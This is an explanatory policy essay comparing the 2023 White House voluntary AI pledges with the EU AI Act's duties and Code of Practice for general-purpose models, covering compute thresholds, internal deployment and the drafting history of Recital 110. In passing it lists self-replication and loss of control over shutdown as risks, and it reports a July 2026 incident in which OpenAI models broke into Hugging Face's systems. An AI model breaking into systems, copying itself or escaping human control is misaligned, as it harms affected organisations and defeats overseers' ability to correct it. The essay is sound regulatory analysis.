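# The 2023 White House AI commitments and the EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models

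## The eight pledges of 2023 and the EU rules for general-purpose AI

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American AI companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on how they would test, protect and describe their most powerful models. On 2 August 2025 the European Union's AI Act began to place legal duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many products. The American pledges and the European duties cover many of the same subjects, including testing models for dangerous behaviour, guarding them against theft, passing on information about risks, and disclosure by developers. They differ in legal force, in the companies and models they cover, and in detail. It is harder to tell how much of the European text was drawn from the American one, because two governments with the same concerns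 can write similar rules independently.

### What the companies promised

*Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm WilmerHale, lists the first seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth and last on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The sixteen include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which compete to train the most capable models, as well as Nvidia, best known for chips, and Palantir, best known for data-analysis software.

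The text they agreed to is a short document, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which sorts the eight pledges under three headings. Two come under safety:

1. The companies will put their models through adversarial testing, also called red-teaming: deliberate attempts, by their own staff and by outsiders, to make a model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards.
2. They will work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

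Two come under security:

3. They will invest in defences against hackers and disloyal insiders to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model (whoever copies the weights has the model).
4. They will give outsiders a reason to find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.

The remaining four come under trust:

5. They will develop ways for users to tell that a sound recording, image or video came from an AI, such as watermarks.
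6. They will publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, which uses are appropriate, and what effects the models may have on society.
7. They will give priority to research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. They will develop and deploy advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

An outsider could check some of these promises, such as whether a company publishes a report with each significant new model or runs a bounty programme. Others are promises of effort. The companies agreed only to "work toward" information sharing, although the detailed text adds a firmer commitment to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The pledge on societal risks is even vaguer. The companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting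 children. The eight pledges include no deadline, no penalty and no regulator to check compliance.

The White House described the pledges as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to follow them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. The administration promised to take executive action and seek bipartisan legislation. It also wanted an international code of conduct for AI developers. The September announcement lists twenty governments that the administration consulted while preparing the pledges, including four EU members (France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands) but not the EU's own institutions.

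### The three layers of the EU rules

The European rules are more complicated because they sit in three kinds of document with different legal weight. The underlying one is the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024 and took effect in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, the finished products that people use, and the particular purposes they serve, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. American developers that do this are covered too. Article 2, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in its *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers of general-purpose models in the Union whether they are based there or in a third country.

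Two articles in that chapter matter most for the comparison. Article 53 binds the providers of all general-purpose models, with an exception for some open-source ones. The current wording, which stands in the European Commission's *Article 53*, contains four main duties. A provider must

- keep technical documentation of the model and hand it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities;
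- give information to downstream providers, the firms that build the model into their own systems, so that they understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used to train the model.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of a smaller class of models, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk (systemic-risk models). These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model is one of them if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The legal definition of "systemic risk" appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models, be able to spread at scale through the products built on them, and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to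 public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Providers must evaluate their systemic-risk models, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The Act defines a serious incident as an event that leads to death, serious harm, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

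The article states these obligations very briefly. The duty to test a systemic-risk model adversarially takes up only part of one sentence, and the article does not specify how much testing is enough or what "adequate" security means against a determined thief.

The second layer, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025 (the Code), is meant to answer such questions. Independent experts drafted it in a process that the AI Office organised. The Code has three chapters. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters help providers of any general-purpose model comply with Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to Article 55, and so only to the few companies with systemic-risk models. No chapter covers the fourth duty of Article 53, the public summary of training content, for which providers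 fill in a template from the AI Office.

The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* lists all twelve of the Code's commitments, each of which the Code breaks down into more specific measures. The Transparency and Copyright chapters have one commitment each, and the Safety and Security chapter has ten. Under those ten, a signatory first adopts a Framework, a standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risks. For each model, it then identifies and analyses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and decides whether to go ahead. It puts safety and security measures in place and sends the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. The last three commitments concern the company more than the model, covering who is responsible for systemic risk, how the company tracks and reports serious incidents, and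 what records it keeps and publishes.

The third layer is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated 18 July. They address the questions a company faces before it reaches any of the duties: whether its model counts as general-purpose, whether the company is the provider, what "placing on the market" covers, and when an open-source release earns an exemption. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

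Suppose a company wants to offer a new language model to European software firms. It can use the guidelines to check whether the model is general-purpose and whether the company is its provider. If both are true, Article 53 requires the company to explain the model's abilities and limits to those firms. The company can record this information in the Model Documentation Form in the Code's Transparency chapter. A company that has not signed the Code must give its customers the same explanation, but has to find its own way to show the Commission that it did.

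### What signing the Code does

Both the pledges and the Code are voluntary, but a company that declines to sign the Code must still meet all the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, whereas one that never made the pledges has no obligations under them. Declining to sign the Code only removes one way of proving compliance. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), from the think tank interface, draws a similar contrast between the Code, which is important because of its connection to the Act, and free-standing promises such as those AI companies made at the Seoul summit. The White House pledges are also free-standing.

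A signatory gains a recognised way to show compliance. Under Article 53(4), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to "demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request to put an EU law into practice. Providers who follow one get a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming that the provider has met its duties, to the extent that the standard covers them. The Act does not give this presumption to providers who follow a code of practice. Article 55(2) has the same arrangement for systemic-risk models.

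Popular accounts often run the two together. Readers of Wikipedia's article on the Code, in the copy titled *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, learn that EU regulators "will assume" that providers who follow the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements. As a statement of law this is wrong. The drafters of the Code wrote the opposite into its first objective, where they recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. EU lawmakers have since repeated the point. In July 2026 they amended the Act, and recital 41 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and adds that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". (A recital is one of the numbered statements of reasons at the head of an EU law. It guides interpretation but imposes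 no duty by itself.)

The AI Office can conclude that a signatory has broken the Act even if it followed the Code, because the legal question in a dispute is whether the provider met Article 53 or 55. A lapse from the Code does not by itself prove a breach of either article, but it weakens the signatory's evidence that it complied.

The same amendment changed how codes are approved. The original Act let the Commission approve a code by an implementing act, a formal legal decision. Lawmakers removed that power in 2026 because they considered a code's legal effect too limited to need it, and the Commission must now publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, which could have left the status of the existing one unclear, but recital 41 states that providers should be able to rely on codes that have passed the adequacy assessment. The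 existing Code already met this condition, because the Commission had issued a favourable opinion on it on 1 August 2025, as the digital-policy project CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

Signing still has advantages. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods would give them. According to the Commission, the AI Office also undertook to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith during the first year, until 2 August 2026. Since that date the Commission has been able to enforce the duties in full, including with fines. Companies that do not sign must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance and persuade the Commission that those means are good enough.

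The Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code and warns that some may take time to appear. They include seven of the sixteen pledging companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, which was in the first group at the White House, is missing. So are Apple and Nvidia, though absence alone is weak evidence of reluctance, because a company that places no general-purpose model on the EU market has no compliance to demonstrate. Elon Musk's xAI never joined the pledges and signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

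### The pledges beside their nearest EU provisions

The table lists each pledge beside the closest provision in the AI Act and the closest commitment in the Code. Commitment numbers refer to the Safety and Security chapter unless the table gives another chapter.

| Pledge | AI Act | Code | How close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial testing | Article 55(1)(a): model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Commitment 3 (risk analysis) | Close, for systemic-risk models |
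| 2. Sharing information on risks | Article 55(1)(c): reports on serious incidents | Commitments 7 (Model Reports) and 9 (serious incidents) | Partial: companies inform the regulator, not each other |
| 3. Protecting unreleased model weights | Article 55(1)(d): cybersecurity | Commitment 6 (security mitigations) | Close, for systemic-risk models |
| 4. Rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses | None specific | Commitment 3, under monitoring after release | Loose |
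| 5. Marking AI-generated audio and images | Article 50(2) and (4), outside the model rules | None; a separate code of June 2026 | Close in aim; the EU rule also covers text |
| 6. Public reports on models | Article 53(1)(a), (b) and (d): documentation and training summary | Transparency chapter, Commitment 1; Commitments 7 and 10 | Partial: much of the information goes to the AI Office or downstream providers |
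| 7. Research on societal risks | None | None | No clear counterpart |
| 8. AI for society's greatest challenges | None | None | No clear counterpart |

A match here means that a pledge and an EU rule cover the same subject. It does not show that the EU copied the White House, because anyone regulating valuable, easily copied software would probably write something about theft.

The second and sixth pledges only partly match the EU rules, which send information to different recipients. In the second pledge, the companies envisaged a group whose members would warn one another, with governments and academics also taking part. The EU rules require each provider to report to its supervisor. Signatories of the Code do have a joint body, the Signatory Taskforce, but the AI Office chairs it and its purpose is the coherent application of the Code. In the sixth pledge, the companies promised to give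 information to the public. European law largely requires them to give it to the AI Office and their business customers instead, and the Code asks signatories with systemic-risk models to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary".

The pledges on research into societal risks and on society's great challenges have no clear counterpart among the EU duties for general-purpose AI models. Article 55 requires providers to address the systemic risks of their own models, but neither it nor Article 53 specifies what they must research or which good causes they must serve. The pledges, in turn, contain nothing resembling the EU duties on copyright and on the summary of training content.

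The EU put watermarking in a different part of the Act, Article 50, which applies to AI systems whatever the size of the model inside. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that since 2 August 2026 companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video have had to place a machine-readable mark in the output, and organisations that use such systems have had to label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The fifth pledge is narrower, since it covers only sound and images and excludes both material that nobody would mistake for reality and the default voices of AI assistants. The Commission published a second voluntary code on 10 June 2026 to help companies comply with Article 50 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice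 on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Gao reported that the first list of signatories included more than 180 organisations, one of them OpenAI. Lawyers at Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling AI-Generated* (2026), expect the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance, but recital 41 applies to this code too, and signing it creates no presumption of compliance either.

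## Which models and companies are covered

Most of the matches in the table hold for only some models. The pledges on testing and public reports apply to models that outperform earlier ones, while the corresponding EU duties in Article 55 depend mainly on how much computation was used to train the model. A model can therefore be covered by only the pledges or only Article 55.

### How the pledges define their models

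Where the July 2023 text mentions particular models, it covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's examples of that frontier were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. All five were therefore exempt, as was any new model that only equalled them. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed this out three days after the announcement and added that narrower systems without GPT-4's breadth would probably be exempt too.

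The clause sets no benchmark for "powerful" and appoints no one to settle disputes. It is also unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. The named models suggest a fixed threshold, which more and more models would pass as the technology improves. If the threshold instead rises with each new leading model, only a model that takes the overall lead is covered, and a company in second place could keep releasing strong models without having committed to test any of them.

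Few of the eight companies that joined in September 2023 were competing with GPT-4, so the July wording might have left most of them with nothing to test. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares each new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". IBM, for example, would have to test a language model that beat its previous best, even if the new model was far behind GPT-4.

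### The AI Act's compute thresholds

The EU measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters (weights) typically takes about that much compute. The test is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

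The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher and is set in the Act itself. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the wording of 27 July 2026, puts it at 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the systemic-risk class. The 2026 amendments did not change the threshold, but the Commission can do so by delegated act.

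For large language models of the common "dense" type, which use every parameter on every piece of text, the guidelines offer a simple estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to change the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed achieved.

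The 10²⁵ threshold applies to cumulative compute, which includes fine-tuning as well as the main training run. Developers must also count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts all 100. Developers can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and, in distillation, the training of the larger "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate. Excluding the parent model's training could keep quite a capable small model under the threshold. The compute estimate must be accurate to within 30%.

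### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the amount before the main training run starts. The Commission can therefore receive a notification months before there is a model to examine.

A provider that thinks its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class can argue this in its notification. It bears the burden of proof and needs evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, because it sees them as a way to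 manage a risk that still exists. The systemic-risk duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII, include the model's size, benchmark results and reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

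The definition changes as the most advanced models improve, but the threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ FLOP. As developers use more compute, more models will exceed the threshold without being anywhere near the most advanced, and the Commission will have to judge them one by one or raise it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues more generally that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law instead of resolving it, with systemic risk as a flexible and uncertain category.

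### The American threshold of 10²⁶

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 also used training compute, but set the main threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the later EU figure. Developers of models above it had to report to the federal government on their training, their protection of model weights and the results of their adversarial testing. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, but California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶.

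Neither Article 51 nor the guidelines explain why the EU chose a lower figure. When EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission described the threshold as capturing the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have excluded it and probably every other model then on sale. The dates and figures suggest, but do not prove, that the United States aimed its order at the next generation of models, whereas the EU wanted to regulate some that people were already using.

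### Open-weight and modified models

The White House pledges make no exception for models whose weights anyone can download. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some obligations, unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. Exempt providers do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content, because publishing the weights reveals little about the data.

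The European Commission interprets "open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. A model also does not qualify if people can access it only through the provider's own website and that website carries paid advertisements.

Companies that modify someone else's model take on a provider's duties only if they change it significantly. The rough test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the modifying company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other.

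A modifier whose changes are large enough to make it a provider has to document only those changes under Article 53. If the original was a systemic-risk model, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the duties in Article 55. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would be large enough to make the modifier a provider.

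### A large model behind the frontier

Suppose a developer plans a model with 250 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their peak speed, training would take about 70 days. The developer knows the total in advance, so it must notify the Commission even if it expects the model to be mediocre.

The developer can send the Commission forecasts showing that the model will trail the leaders by a wide margin. These would support its case under the definition of high-impact capabilities, although the Commission will also consider that the model's training compute is three times the threshold. If the developer has signed the Code, it cannot just wait for the Commission's answer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must confirm their Framework within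 four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before launch. The developer might therefore finish a Framework and then learn that it did not need one. Even if the Commission accepts its argument, Article 53 still applies because the model is a general-purpose one.

The result is less clear under the American rules. The model's training compute would be well below the old 10²⁶ reporting threshold but above the estimate for GPT-4. Because training methods have improved since 2023, it would probably outperform the models the White House named. If the July pledges refer to the 2023 frontier, the developer must test the model and publish a report, but if they refer to the current frontier, it doesn't have to do either. Under the September wording, it must do both whenever the model is the best it has made.

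### A frontier model that never leaves the company

If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the EU threshold, and lets only its own staff use it, the pledges require little beyond protecting the weights. Adversarial testing and public reports are required only when the model is released publicly.

Some internal models clearly fall under the AI Act. If a company plans to release a model, the systemic-risk duties apply throughout the model's life, starting with the main training run and including any internal use before release. The Commission also treats everything a provider develops from one such run as a single model, so in its view a stronger internal version of a model already on the market is not a separate model. The dispute is over whether the Act covers models that never reach the market in any version.

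The argument that the Act does not cover models a company uses only internally starts from Article 2, which applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models "on the market". AI systems can also be covered through "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union, but lawmakers did not extend this trigger to models. They also excluded from the definition of a general-purpose model any model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

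Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out the opposing case in detail. Staff usually use a model through a coding agent or another tool with access to files and computers, and such a tool is an AI system. If the company makes the tool available to its staff in Europe, it arguably puts a system into service there. Under another sentence of recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market, so the duties for models would apply. Pistillo adds that it would be odd for the Act to cover an internal tool built on a narrow model but not one built on a far more capable general-purpose model.

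The Commission's guidelines cover some internal use. Their examples of placing a model on the market include internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial products might well qualify. Supporters of broader coverage can also cite the statement in recital 97 that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", though it is unclear whether this overrides the exception for internal processes in the sentence before it.

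The main weakness of Pistillo's argument is that it relies on a recital, which cannot override an article. Pistillo uses the same rule to reject a broad reading of a different recital. One could reply that recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means, but a court could find that it stretches the phrase too far. It is also hard to identify any use in the Union if all the staff and servers are in California. Pistillo answers that the Act also covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, such as research results that a company shares with its European office.

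A developer might also claim the exemption in Article 2(6) for models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which separates small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. On this reading, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study the flaw would be exempt, but using a model to speed up work on the next commercial release would not. EU data-protection law supports a broader reading, since it counts technological development and privately funded work as scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. Apollo Research, where Pistillo works, takes this to mean the time before any deployment, including internal deployment.

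The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role", and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Christoph Winter, general editor of a new legal commentary on these parts of the Act to which Pistillo contributed, is more cautious. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), he concedes that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The argument that the Act covers an in-house model looks fairly good for one that keeps a commercial service running in Europe, and much weaker for one used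 only for research outside the EU.

### A model released before August 2025

A third developer trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and released it in the EU in March 2025. Under Article 111(3), the developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duties. If it had released the model after 2 August 2025, they would have applied from the day of release.

The extra time applies throughout the model's life, and the Commission treats later versions from the same main training run as the same model. An update released in 2026 therefore seems to keep the 2027 deadline, while a successor from a new training run does not. This gives developers some reason to keep improving an old model, though competition probably matters more to them than an eighteen-month delay in compliance.

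The developer does not have to retrain the model, or make it unlearn anything, where the developer cannot undo its past actions. If the developer no longer has some information about the training data, or could recover it only with disproportionate effort, it must disclose and justify the gap in its copyright policy and public summary.

The rules were tighter for systemic-risk models that developers had trained, were training or were planning for release after 2 August 2025. The Commission expected developers to notify it of these models within two weeks of that date.

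The pledges have no transition period. If this developer was a pledging company and the frontier is fixed at its 2023 level, its commitments to adversarial testing and a public report applied when it released the model, 29 months before the EU deadline.

### Which companies are on each list

The White House arranged the pledges with sixteen companies, whereas any provider of a general-purpose model can sign the EU's Code of Practice. A developer outside the EU can stay out of the EU rules by clearly excluding the EU from the distribution and use of its model. If another firm builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that firm becomes the model's provider under the rules.

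The table compares the pledging companies with the European Commission's list of signatories as it stood in August 2026.

| Group | Signed the Code | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Pledged in July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Inflection AI, Meta |
| Pledged in September 2023 | Cohere, IBM | Adobe, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability |
| Pledged in July 2024 | None | Apple |
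| Never pledged | 14 companies, including Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs; xAI for one chapter only | |

Five of the first seven companies to make the White House commitments signed the EU's Code of Practice, but only two of the nine that joined later did. The Code's fourteen other signatories include several European developers that the White House had not approached, such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha. China's DeepSeek and Alibaba have neither made the commitments nor signed the Code, though the EU's AI Act can cover them too.

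PPC Land, a marketing industry news site, reported in July 2025 that Meta was refusing to sign the Code, for reasons related to the dispute over how it was written. The Commission suggests that companies that don't sign compare their own measures with the Code point by point, and warns them to expect more requests for information. The same applies to xAI for the two chapters it did not sign.

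## How the pledges' list of risks reached EU law

The first pledge names five areas of risk for developers to look for when testing their models: weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. A recital of the AI Act uses very similar wording, which is the best textual evidence that the pledges influenced EU law. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the European Parliament had voted for a general duty to assess risks before the pledges existed, and because the wording reached the Act through a G7 document.

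### What the European Parliament had already voted for

On 14 June 2023, five weeks before the White House announcement, the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the official summary in the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position added an Article 28b on providers of "foundation models". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the definition covered models that developers train on large and varied data, that produce general rather than specialised output, and that other firms can adapt to many different tasks. This is roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose AI model.

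Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, a provider of a foundation model had to

- identify and reduce the risks it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and fundamental rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document those that remained;
- examine its data sources for suitability and possible biases;
- achieve appropriate levels of safety, cybersecurity, predictability and interpretability, and check them through extensive testing and through model evaluations that involved independent experts;
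- write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers, and keep the documentation for ten years;
- run a quality management system, limit energy use and register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models also had to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Article 28b applied to every foundation model, including open-source ones, with no compute threshold and no separate class for the most capable models.

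Several EU duties that look like legally binding versions of the American promises are therefore older than the promises. The Parliament had already asked for risk assessment, testing with outside experts, cybersecurity and documentation, and its lead committees had approved almost the same sentence on risks before the full vote. The member states had asked for much less. Kutterer (2024) explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the position they adopted on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT, covered general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. Developers could have avoided it by forbidding such uses in their terms.

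Article 28b listed things a model might harm, such as health or democracy, but not the dangerous capabilities that might cause the harm. It did not mention weapons, hacking, control of machinery or self-replication. Of the five areas in the first pledge, it included only bias, in the duty to examine data sources.

### One list in four documents

In July 2023 the White House promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7, a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the EU also attends, produced one within months. The European Commission released the text, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023), on 30 October 2023, the day of President Biden's executive order.

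The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the G7 Code of Conduct) lists eleven voluntary actions. Each of the eight White House pledges has a counterpart among them, and the three additional actions concern risk-management policies, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. The code and the pledges also share many phrases. Both list "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" as ways to encourage people to report weaknesses, and both call for AI developers to guard against disloyal insiders as carefully as they guard "their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets".

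According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, G7 digital ministers endorsed the wider policy package on 1 December 2023. EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act a week later. Those negotiations produced Recital 110, and Kutterer was already describing its list of risks in January 2024.

The official wording, in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, has two parts. The first describes systemic risks in general terms, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes, and has no parallel in the first pledge. The second lists specific dangers, which it attributes to "international approaches" without naming any. Regulating "systemic risk" also has a European precedent in the Digital Services Act, which already required the largest online platforms to assess such risks. Kutterer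 finds the same two-tier structure in the rules for models.

The last of the four documents is the Code's Safety and Security chapter. In Appendix 1.4, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, set out four "specified systemic risks", which every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
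- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The appendix cites recital 110 and repeats its reference to "international approaches". The table compares the four documents.

| Subject | First pledge (July 2023) | G7 Code of Conduct (October 2023) | Recital 110 (2024) | The Code's Appendix 1.4 (July 2025) |
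|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lower barriers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use"; nuclear weapons absent | Adds nuclear risks and "non-state actors"; has "design acquisition" without the comma | Keeps nuclear risks and "design acquisition"; drops "non-state actors" | Specified risk; adds accidents, release and distribution |
| Cyberattacks | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use"; notes defensive benefits | Adds "offensive"; changes "aid" to "enable"; keeps the note | Keeps "offensive" and "enabled"; drops the note | Specified risk; keeps "vulnerability discovery" and "operational use"; adds "attack scaling" |
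| Physical systems | "capacity to control physical systems" | Adds "interfere with critical infrastructure" | Keeps both | Absent as a separate risk; Appendix 1.3 lists it as a source of risk |
| Self-replication | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Adds "training other models" | Keeps both | One possible cause of loss of control |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination"; adds risks to individuals and communities | Keeps both | Absent |
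| Disinformation and privacy | Absent | Added | Kept | Partly present, under harmful manipulation |
| Chain reactions | Absent | Added | Kept | Absent; Appendix 1.2 lists them as an aggravating feature |
| Control in line with human intent | Absent | Absent | Added | Specified risk: loss of control |

The errors that Recital 110 shares with the G7 text are better evidence of copying than the subjects they share. The pledge lists four activities connected with weapons: development, design, acquisition and use. The G7 text omits the comma after "design" and so refers to "design acquisition", which has no obvious meaning. Recital 110 contains the same phrase. The missing comma alone could be a coincidence, but the recital also repeats the G7's other changes, including "offensive" cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure and models that train other models. It also repeats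 the G7's warning of a chain reaction that affects "an entire domain activity", an odd phrase in English. The recital never restores the pledge's wording where the G7 changed it.

The recital's wording also suggests that someone rewrote the G7's sentences. The G7 was concerned about lower barriers to entry, "including for non-state actors", for weapons development. The recital omits the non-state actors but keeps "including", so it refers to lower barriers "including for weapons development". Its passage on hacking is missing the word "which" in "the ways in vulnerability discovery ... can be enabled". An earlier version, which the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, was even closer to the G7's text. It used the G7's phrase "devote attention" to the risks, where the final text has "pay attention".

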